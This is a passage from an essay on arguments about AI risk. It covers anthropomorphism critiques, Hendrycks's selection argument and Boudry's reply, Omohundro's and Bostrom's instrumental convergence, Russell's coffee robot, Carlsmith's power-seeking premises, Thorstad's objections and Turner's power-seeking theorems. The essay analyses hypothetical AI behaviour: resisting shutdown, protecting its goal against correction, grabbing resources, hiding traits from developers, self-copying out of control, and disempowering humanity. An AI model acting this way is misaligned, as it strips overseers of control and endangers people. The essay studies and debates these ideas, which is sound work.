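Pinker also relied on predictions about technology. In 2015 he called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow", and in 2018 he knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence. Both remarks are now outdated. His psychological argument doesn't depend on them, but his confidence in safeguards did, because he expected people to have plenty of time to learn from each small step, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

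### The strawberry fields of Silicon Valley

The version of this objection most relevant to efficiency comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth's surface with strawberry fields, ending civilisation as a side effect. He asks why technologists don't find this absurd, as most people do. He answers that they already work for companies that behave this way, since startups try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and ignore whatever they break.

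Chiang accepts that the fears are probably sincere. He thinks they reveal that the people who have them can't conceive of moderation as a virtue and have therefore created "a devil in their own image".

He has a point about the word "inefficient". A town on good building land is wasteful only to someone who wants as much as possible of whatever else could go there. Many goals have a stopping point, and a person who wants strawberries for tea is content with a bowl. Anyone who writes a scenario in which the AI always wants more output is assuming that its goal has no stopping point, and that assumption may well feel more natural to someone who has spent years trying to maximise growth.

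The assumption that AI would have these motives may be a projection and still be true. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that a likeness between two things is a strange reason to think one of them won't exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that fusion power will never exist. He thought superintelligences would resemble corporations because both are "non-human optimizers". For example, everybody who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy spending time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

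Alexander is also wary of diagnosing projection. He describes amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she is projecting her own hatred onto him, and are shocked when he turns out to be abusing the children. He also thinks Chiang is wrong to attribute the projection to Silicon Valley, because the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he believes was living in Chicago, before Silicon Valley took any interest in it.

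One of Alexander's readers noticed a simpler problem. Chiang claims that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that technology billionaires think AI is dangerous. This can reassure people about AI only if capitalism is harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. His essay also gives a real example of the cost explanation. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Nobody at Uber had to despise the drivers to do this. As Chiang says, though, humans are still in charge of corporations, and they can stop and reconsider even if the market doesn't reward them for it.

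### Could competition breed the drives back in?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection applies to AI. *The Selfish Machine*, a 2025 paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich in *Philosophical Studies*, sets out his argument and gives the fullest answer to it. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition, on which natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, some leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the traits responsible. The definition doesn't mention genes or living things. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet it because they vary, developers copy the successful ones, and later systems keep many features of earlier ones.

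Hendrycks also predicts that competition will push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever agents work best, because those that don't will lose to rivals that do. He expects that "those agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". If he is right, selection could give AI the same drives it gave us, and much faster, because software can be copied faster than any animal breeds.

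Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and many breeders have used it to make dogs meek and obedient, by killing dogs that attacked people or not letting them breed. Hendrycks's definition of natural selection therefore covers dog breeding, but his conclusion that selection produces selfishness holds only for evolution in the wild. Predicting whether a creature will be selfish requires knowing whether somebody else controls its reproduction, and at present people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come about through GPT-4 outcompeting other language models and making slightly different copies of itself.

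They add that AI development is only loosely Darwinian in other ways too. Evolution usually makes small changes within a lineage, whereas developers borrow ideas from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, with at least some understanding of what the changes will do.

This answers the argument from the definition, but Hendrycks can still say that competition leaves the breeders no choice. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades.

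The comparison with airlines offers less reassurance to people who don't choose the AI. Passengers choose the airline and are also the ones who die if it crashes. A company that buys an AI to find sites for data centres is choosing on behalf of its shareholders, and the people who live on those sites have no say. Competition might then favour an agent that is perfectly obedient to its owner and ruthless towards everybody else. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this possibility, warning that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines. Regulation can protect third parties, as it has protected people who live near nuclear plants, but Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its own makers don't understand how it works.

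An intelligent AI might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair defence against Hendrycks, but if selfishness came from another part of training, deception would explain why selection failed to remove it. They grant that their argument doesn't rule out such a catastrophe, and that knowing natural selection was not to blame would be little consolation.

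In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomed the distinction but thought we were further from ecosystem scenarios than they suggested.

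In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even the breeder scenario can go wrong. Testers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they are likely to miss rare but catastrophic failures. The reply also cites reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, which might let them escape the breeder's control. Its full title says the threat is "too grave to be left to intuition", but part of its case is that its authors' intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. The argument about testing is much stronger, because dog breeders had centuries to find out which dogs would bite, and a bite did limited damage.

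Everyone in this exchange agrees that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and competed for resources. Boudry expects the survivors of such a contest to be like hardy weeds, which take what they need and are very difficult to remove. Such selection would produce AIs that have a use for our land and tend to resist being switched off, which are the cost and interference explanations. Showing that it would also produce contempt for slow and wasteful humans would take a further argument, which nobody in this exchange offers.

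### Revenge, disgust and lawnmowers

The people who worry most about extinction accept much of this critique. Yudkowsky warned about anthropomorphic bias in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, also calls much of the speculation about advanced AI "anthropomorphically biased".

One example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the claim that AIs will take revenge on humanity because we made them work hard without pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is likely to destroy humanity, but they reject this argument because it assumes without justification that an AI would have something like human resentment. A machine could be highly intelligent without the brain circuits that make people vengeful or attached to fairness.

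They also name the opposite mistake, *mechanomorphism*, which is the habit of assuming that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, rigid and oblivious. Their example is an AI that, like a runaway lawnmower, carries on with its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else. They think that an AI skilled at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care.

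*The Matrix* makes both mistakes in one of its premises, that machines regard human illogic and emotion with disgust. The machines are supposed to be cold because they are machines, but disgust is an emotion. Grok's complaint about "emotional parasites" has the same flaw, because it treats emotion as beneath a machine but has an agitated tone itself.

Some of the critics' best arguments are against mechanomorphism. Pinker's 2018 essay describes an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town, not caring about the people who drown. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet stupid enough to misunderstand a simple instruction. He is right if the AI has misunderstood. But the AI he describes doesn't care, which is a matter of goals, and he has already said that goals are extraneous to intelligence. He also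 says that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence. That may be so, but it helps the town only if the residents' survival is among the AI's goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess as an example of a machine achieving a human result without human motives. In 1989 the world champion Garry Kasparov declared, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought a program would lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn, which he described as "a wonderful and extremely human move". A person would have needed a feel for the position to make that sacrifice, but Deep Blue found it by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. It also had no love of chess or wish to prove itself, which a young human player would have needed to become a champion. Kasparov won the 1996 match, but Deep Blue beat him the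 following year.

LeCun and Zador's readers could draw the wrong conclusion in the same way. An AI may lack the drive that makes people seize power, but it could still seize power, just as Deep Blue won at chess without the human drive to win.

### Is the word "goal" a projection too?

Boudry answers the chess example well by pointing out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. In his essay for Human Progress, he extends the charge of projection from contempt and dominance to instrumental convergence itself. Proponents say their argument requires no emotions, only a goal and some reasoning about means, but he thinks using the word "goal" already projects a human trait onto AI.

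He argues that an animal's goals persist from one situation to the next, and that it resists interference with them because evolution selected for survival and reproduction. An engineered goal can be conditional and temporary. Designers can tell a system to pursue a goal only while it is running, always subject to further instructions, and never to resist being shut down. He thinks building anything else would obviously be foolish.

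In a Human Progress discussion with readers, Boudry says that an intelligent drone instructed to find a target and blow itself up has no instinct for self-preservation. A reader objects that the drone does preserve itself until it arrives, since it can't complete the mission if it explodes on the way. Both are right, because the drone avoids obstacles in order to reach its target, which makes survival an instrumental goal and not a final one. The important case is when the operator cancels the mission. Boudry says the drone wouldn't mind, which is true if its designers succeeded in making the goal as conditional as he describes.

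This objection is stronger than the one about alpha males because it applies even to arguments that leave out lust for power. But it depends on what developers build, and on whether training gives them what they meant to build. If a design would be foolish, that is some evidence that developers won't choose it, but not evidence about how often they might end up with it by accident.

Boudry also concedes to one of his readers that a system able to take over the world against determined human resistance would need long-term plans, stable dispositions and self-preservation, and that it would then be fair to say it had genuine goals. He denies only that such a system would come about automatically as AI became more intelligent. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how likely people are to produce such a system, intentionally or not, and the origin of human ambition has little bearing on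 that question.

### Mercy is a human trait as well

If natural selection explains human cruelty, it also explains human kindness. Boudry and Friederich, summarising Hendrycks, note that altruism can evolve when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. So if the fact that an AI never evolved is a reason to think it won't hate us, it is also a reason not to count on it to be grateful to its makers or to pity the weak.

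Some hopeful scenarios also project human motives onto AI. Boudry criticises Noah Smith for expecting that AIs which had subjugated us would be "pretty nice to us" and keep us as "well-cared-for pets", and asks why an AI would want pets. People are fascinating chiefly to other people, so an AI might not spare us out of fascination either. We also cannot rely on it to get bored with conquest. Bostrom's sand-counting superintelligence would have no reason to stop counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a task that a person would give up within a day.

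Chiang makes a subtler version of the same mistake. He used to find it odd that these imaginary AIs could solve problems no human could, yet never stepped back, as most adults have done, to ask whether their plan was "really a good idea". The strawberry AI could ask itself that question, but if strawberries were its only final goal, the answer would always be yes. Chiang says it ought to realise that covering the planet with strawberry fields isn't in its own interest, but that would be true only if it wanted something besides strawberries.

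None of this means an AI would be merciless. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be docile because developers keep the systems that behave well and discard those that don't. Their expectation is not a projection, because they give a cause for it.

In the popular story, an AI that is smarter and faster than humans comes to despise them for being inefficient. The critics are right that contempt doesn't follow from greater ability, so the story fails unless someone can show what would cause the contempt.

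The objection does not undermine the cost and interference explanations, because they assume only indifference. A critic can still dispute how much the AI stands to gain. If its goal has a stopping point, as most people's appetite for strawberries does, the town's site may be worth very little to it. If it accepts cancellation as readily as Boudry's drone, it loses nothing when the residents interfere.

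## Instrumental convergence: reasons to harm humans that need no human psychology

Boudry's drone avoids trees because a crash would stop it from reaching its target. People who think AI could be dangerous answer the charge of projection with cases like this one, in which a system protects itself as a means to another goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known early version of this answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, even those with harmless-looking goals, will have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Designers can therefore remove a drive if they know it exists and know how to remove it.

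Four years later Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It states that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He argues that this lets us predict some of what a superintelligence would do even when we know almost nothing about its final goal. He expects the method to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

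### What a chess robot would need

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers. His example is a robot whose only final goal is to play as much good chess as it can.

A chess-playing robot can't play chess while it is switched off. If it can foresee being switched off, it has a reason to stop people from doing so, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, but that some adults in his audiences have angrily disputed it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the same point about machines in general, which may have grounds to keep running whenever their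 task would otherwise go unfinished. Bostrom adds that the goal must extend some way into the future. He also points out that software can copy itself, so an AI might have no reason to protect one machine if another would carry on the same work.

The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) considers an attempt to make it play checkers as well. The robot would resist, because splitting its time between the two games would leave less for chess. It judges the change by its current goal, so any enjoyment or success it might later have at checkers doesn't count. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser invited to consider preserving ecosystems. The maximiser judges each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it keeps the goal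 it has.

In exceptional cases, an agent gives up some of its goal because it expects to do even worse by keeping it. The 2021 paper imagines a more powerful AI kidnapping the paperclip maximiser and ordering it to adopt ecosystem preservation. Omohundro suggests that a system might give itself a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would set back its other goals, and let its enemies know in order to deter them. A system that has run out of money might sell part of its goal to a marketer.

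Whether the robot should improve itself depends on how long it expects to run. Suppose an upgrade would take a day to install and let it play 1 per cent more chess every day afterwards. The extra chess would make up for the lost day after 100 days, so the robot should install the upgrade at once if it expects to run for a century, but not if it expects to run for only a week. Omohundro thinks trying to forbid such changes is hopeless, because a capable system would treat any barrier as another problem to solve. If its designers gave it something like nausea at the thought of rewriting its own code, it might build a second program to do the rewriting.

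Bostrom is more cautious on this point. An agent with good advisers may need little intelligence of its own, and thinking uses resources. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Finally, more computers and more electricity would let the robot play more chess. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost any goal, and says that, by default, a system gives little weight to whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom argues that even an AI whose goals concerned only one small region could use material from elsewhere to compute better plans for that region and to build defences around it. But he limits this argument to agents that can acquire resources easily. Expansion might not be worth the effort for an AI with primitive technology, or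 for one whose rivals had already taken everything within reach.

These derivations give the reasons for harm that remained when we removed contempt from the story of the town and the data centre. Resource acquisition gives an AI a reason to take the town's land and water, which would support more computers. Self-preservation and goal preservation give it a reason to stop people from interfering, because they might unplug the robot or make it play checkers.

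### Fetching the coffee

Russell's line that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead applies the same reasoning to a robot with a much smaller goal.

Russell and LeCun argued about this publicly on Facebook in October 2019, after Scientific American published LeCun and Zador's essay on the Terminator. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. The robot maximizes its expected reward by pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off. Russell regarded this as a mathematical observation that doesn't depend on the robot feeling hatred or loving power.

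LeCun answered that the robot would no longer have a reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He thought that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that competent ones could add terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved in a way they hadn't foreseen. In Omohundro's terms, he expected designers to counteract the drive.

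Both positions fit into one inequality. Let $p$ be the chance that the person switches the robot off, $v$ the value it places on completing its task and $h$ the penalty its designers have attached to disabling somebody. The robot presses the button when

$$pv > h.$$

In Russell's toy problem $h$ is zero, so any positive $p$ is enough. LeCun wants to make $h$ large. This is easy for a single cup. If $p$ is 0.01 and the cup is worth 1, any penalty above 0.01 protects the person. But if the same robot is responsible for a million cups across a chain of cafés, and the person at the switch could stop them all, the penalty has to exceed 10,000, so one that was ample for a single cup could be far too small.

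LeCun's argument holds for a robot with a single errand, but less clearly for one with a standing order. A designer could make the penalty for disabling a person infinite, but would then have to define what counts as disabling someone. A robot that never presses the button might still lock the kitchen door behind it to keep people out. LeCun would presumably add a term to the objective to prevent this. Adding terms as problems appear is sensible, but it works only if the robot lets people change its objective, and a robot that protects its goal would not.

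### Does an agent have to protect its goal?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that this last step is a mistake. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to whatever ends one has) from *ends-rationality* (choosing ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality, since they allow an AI to have any final goal.

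Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. On this view she was never irrational, because there was no cake to eat on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a related idea. On one common reading of what rationality requires, a person who intends an end but not the necessary means can correct this either by intending the means or by dropping the end.

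A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* tells a similar story about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. The critic says she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something she needs to get one.

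Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection, and they reply that a goal is a special kind of means. Someone who abandons a goal no longer has it by the time they fail to achieve it, so abandoning it can't make them fail at a goal they still have. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in refusing the necessary means, which Marian does on the first day, and not in the later failure. I see nothing in the authors' reply that would persuade someone who wanted the wall blue and was standing in front of it with a brush.

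Another commenter puts the disagreement in symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $V_t$ the agent's measure of value at that time, with $t_0$ as the present. An agent could try to maximise either of these totals:

$$\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

The agent on the left judges the whole future by its present values, so it normally protects them. The agent on the right judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it would like to give itself a trivially easy goal. Southan says his argument assumes neither formula. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful and rational, and denies only that instrumental rationality forbids giving it up.

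The timing problem is therefore a narrower result than its title suggests. It may defeat the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals, but it doesn't imply that any AI will abandon them. Southan finds it plausible that the systems people build will have self-preserving preferences for other reasons. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving desires. An AI that dropped its goals without resistance wouldn't necessarily be safe either, since nobody would know what it would pursue next.

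### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

A tendency to resist unplugging is still a long way from a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the steps in between. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people. He argues that by 2070:

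1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with a very large impact, say more than \$1 trillion of damage.
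5. Some of this will scale up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith put the chance that all of them are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

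Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with almost any objective, a system whose objective is slightly off will have a reason to seek power (premise 4), and it will be hard to find a useful objective that power wouldn't help achieve (premise 3). The first two premises are about technology and money, and the last two depend on how far the problem spreads and what is lost.

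Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination to explain how it differs from an ordinary accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the clean-up, whereas a system with a reason to keep its power would work against the people who wanted to contain it. Carlsmith also tries to avoid Omohundro's assumption that an AI maximises a utility function. He assumes only that the AI makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a reasonably accurate model of the world.

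### Robbing a bank

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and argues that they aren't enough to make the case for catastrophe, which needs a third.

- *Goal Realization*: there are things, such as power, that would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
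- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Sharadin disputes even Goal Realization, arguing in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts undermine his argument. Thorstad objects to the steps that follow it.

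Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. So the fact that money is useful to him doesn't mean he will pursue it by every available means. Similarly, the fact that power is useful doesn't mean an AI would disempower humanity to get it. Anyone who claims that it would has to show that the AI cares very little about whether humanity is disempowered.

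We can't conclude that an AI would harm humans just because it is misaligned. Thorstad takes "misaligned" to mean that an AI's goals are undesirable from a human point of view, which would include an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. That AI might encourage people to drink more tea, but it would still have all its other values to stop it from seizing the world's tea plantations.

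Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI attaches far too little importance to human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, the AI may attach some importance to disempowerment, but it values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the loss. In the inequality for clearing the town, $G + R > C + wN$, underweighting makes $w$, the weight on each life, too small, while swamping makes $G$, the gain from the site, so large that even a decent $w$ doesn't change the result. The green-tea AI has neither problem unless its fondness for tea grows without limit.

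Is there reason to expect errors on that scale? Thorstad considers the evidence that training goes wrong, and there is plenty of it. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They trained another to open chests with keys, but in an environment with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. In the first case the designers rewarded the wrong thing, and in the second the agent learned a goal that matched theirs only in the training environment.

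Thorstad accepts that errors like these may occur in advanced systems and escape notice. But he says that no existing example of a goal carrying over badly is nearly as severe as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many involve very simple systems. He describes the examples fairly, but an agent in a game about keys has no opportunity to disempower anybody, so its mistakes are small however wrong its goal is. The examples show that training can produce the wrong goal, but they are little evidence of how much damage a capable system would cause in pursuing one.

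### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

Thorstad's more interesting argument is about language models. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad gave the same aim to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone to speed things up, it refused, saying that its purpose would be to save lives and relieve suffering.

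The stock example of a literal-minded machine dates from when people expected to write an AI's goal as a formula, which would leave out everything its author forgot to mention. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can infer much of what an instruction leaves unsaid, and Thorstad is right that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would be worse at this than GPT-4o.

Yudkowsky and Soares have already replied that an AI might understand and not care. Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis supports this reply. He cites David Hume, who thought that a belief about what is good can't move anyone to act unless they also have some desire. Bostrom's argument works even if Hume was wrong, as long as an intelligent agent can have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs.

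GPT-4o's answer about tumours doesn't show whether the model cares about patients, because a model that cared about something else and knew what people wanted to hear would also refuse. Thorstad himself notes earlier in the paper that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. His conversation with GPT-4o is good evidence that the model understands the instruction, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a laboratory and no supervision.

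Still, this reply implies that developers have at least one problem fewer. If a system knows what people mean, the right target is available to it, and training then has to make it act on that knowledge. The system might not care, but for Carlsmith's third premise to hold, that outcome must be difficult to avoid. The orthogonality thesis can't show this, because it concerns which minds are possible.

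### Single-minded agents with open-ended goals

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are not anthropomorphic, because they derive each tendency from a goal and some foresight, without assuming anything like resentment or pride. Omohundro makes his argument sound anthropomorphic when he says that his robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", but he is describing how it would look from outside, and his argument doesn't depend on the comparison.

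Thorstad's bank robbery example relies, if anything, more on human psychology. He declines to rob the bank because he has the mix of values most people have, and he observes that most normal humans find world domination unappealing. An AI may not share that reluctance, for the same reason it may not share our spite. The example does show that an action's usefulness to an agent isn't enough to predict whether the agent will take it. We also need to know what else the agent values, and the derivations rest on their own assumption about that.

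The chess robot is dangerous because its only goal is chess and no amount of chess is enough. An argument by Omohundro might seem to justify expecting AIs to have goals like this. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so a self-improving AI has an incentive to make its preferences consistent. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that can't be exploited in this way behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score.

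But the theorem doesn't specify which function. A robot could assign 1 to any outcome in which one cup of coffee arrives and nobody is hurt, and 0 to every other outcome. Its preferences would be consistent, and it would have no use for a second cup. So an agent can be consistent without being single-minded or having an open-ended goal.

Bostrom argues that a modest goal would not be enough to keep us safe. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check that there were 32, that they met the specification, and that its earlier checks were sound. Each check would be less valuable than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

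An AI with a limited goal is fairly safe if it has even a little concern for people, but complete indifference or an unlimited goal can undo that protection. Suppose earlier checks have reduced the chance of a mistake to one in a million. Another check can then add at most a millionth of the value of the whole goal, so an AI that placed even that much value on the town would skip the check and leave the town alone. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would need far more concern for people, because there would always be a site somewhere that could yield enough paperclips to outweigh a small concern.

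Even if LeCun and Boudry are right that only a fool would build a powerful system with an unlimited goal, someone could give a system such a goal without writing "without limit" into the instructions. A company that puts an AI in charge of its profits will probably ask for as much profit as possible, and it has no commercial reason to name a figure at which the AI should stop.

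## What the mathematical results on power-seeking show

The case for instrumental convergence has so far rested on examples, such as a robot that plays chess, another that fetches coffee, and a machine that makes paperclips. A sceptic could suspect that people picked these goals because power happens to serve them. Several researchers have therefore tried to consider every goal an agent could have in a simple model, whatever the goal is about, and work out how many would give the agent a reason to stay on or gather resources. Since the model contains no human traits, the result can't depend on them.

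The simplest version is a count. Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down or stay on. Shutdown leads to a single outcome, while staying on gives it a free choice among $n$ others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the $n+1$ outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, so shutdown is best for only

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

of its possible goals. With nine other outcomes, that is one goal in ten. An agent with any of the other goals stays on because shutdown would cost it the outcome it wants most, and it doesn't need a fear of death for that.

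The count is fragile, though, because it depends on how we divide up the outcomes and treats all goals as equally likely, which they wouldn't be if somebody had built the AI for a purpose. It also counts an AI that stays on to conquer the world the same as one that stays on to finish a harmless task. The published theorems are more sophisticated, but much of the debate about them concerns these same weaknesses.

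### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the best-known theorems of this kind. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent is always in one of a finite number of states and each action moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A *reward function* $R$ gives every state a number, and this represents the agent's goal. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time,

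$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is its state at step $t$ and the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the future. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A *policy* tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy gets the highest possible total. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

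In the main example, the agent starts at a point with three exits. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The others lead to a room on the left and a room on the right, and it can't come back from either. Each room has two spots beyond its entrance. The agent can stay indefinitely in either spot on the right, but in only one on the left. If it steps onto the other left-hand spot, it has to step straight back.

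The right-hand room seems to offer the most freedom and shutdown the least. To make this precise, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$. The power of $s$ is then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ stands for an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do, on average, if given a random goal.

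Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in shutdown gets whatever that one state is worth, so its power is 1/2. In the right-hand room it can stay in the better of two spots, and the better of two such random numbers averages 2/3. On the left, an agent standing where it can stay has a power of

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

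or about 0.59 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. This is lower than on the right because the better spot may be the one it has to keep leaving. No other agent appears in the example, so this kind of power doesn't have to be power over anyone.

Unlike these figures, the theorems don't depend on how we draw the rewards. They cover "most" reward functions, and Turner and colleagues define "most" by relabelling. We start with any reward function, keep its list of numbers, and assign the numbers to the states in every possible order. If the only states are shutdown and the two spots on the right, and the rewards are 5, 1 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of these, and one of the spots gets it in the other four, so staying on is best in four of the six. An option is better for most reward functions if, whatever list of numbers we start with, it is better than the alternative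 under at least as many relabellings as it is worse.

Turner and colleagues prove two main results with this definition. If the futures available from state A include a copy of those available from state B, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. The second result is similar but concerns actions. If going right opens up a copy of everything that going left does, then going right is optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent has no other way into either room.

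The proof matches each spot on the left with a spot on the right. Swapping the rewards of matched spots pairs each goal that makes left strictly better with one that makes right strictly better, so the goals that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. Going right also lets the agent stay in a spot whose counterpart on the left it would have to leave, so for some lists of rewards, strictly more goals favour right.

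A further result covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. When such an agent could end up in any of several resting states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any given one of them. Shutdown is a resting state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the game-over screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of different patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

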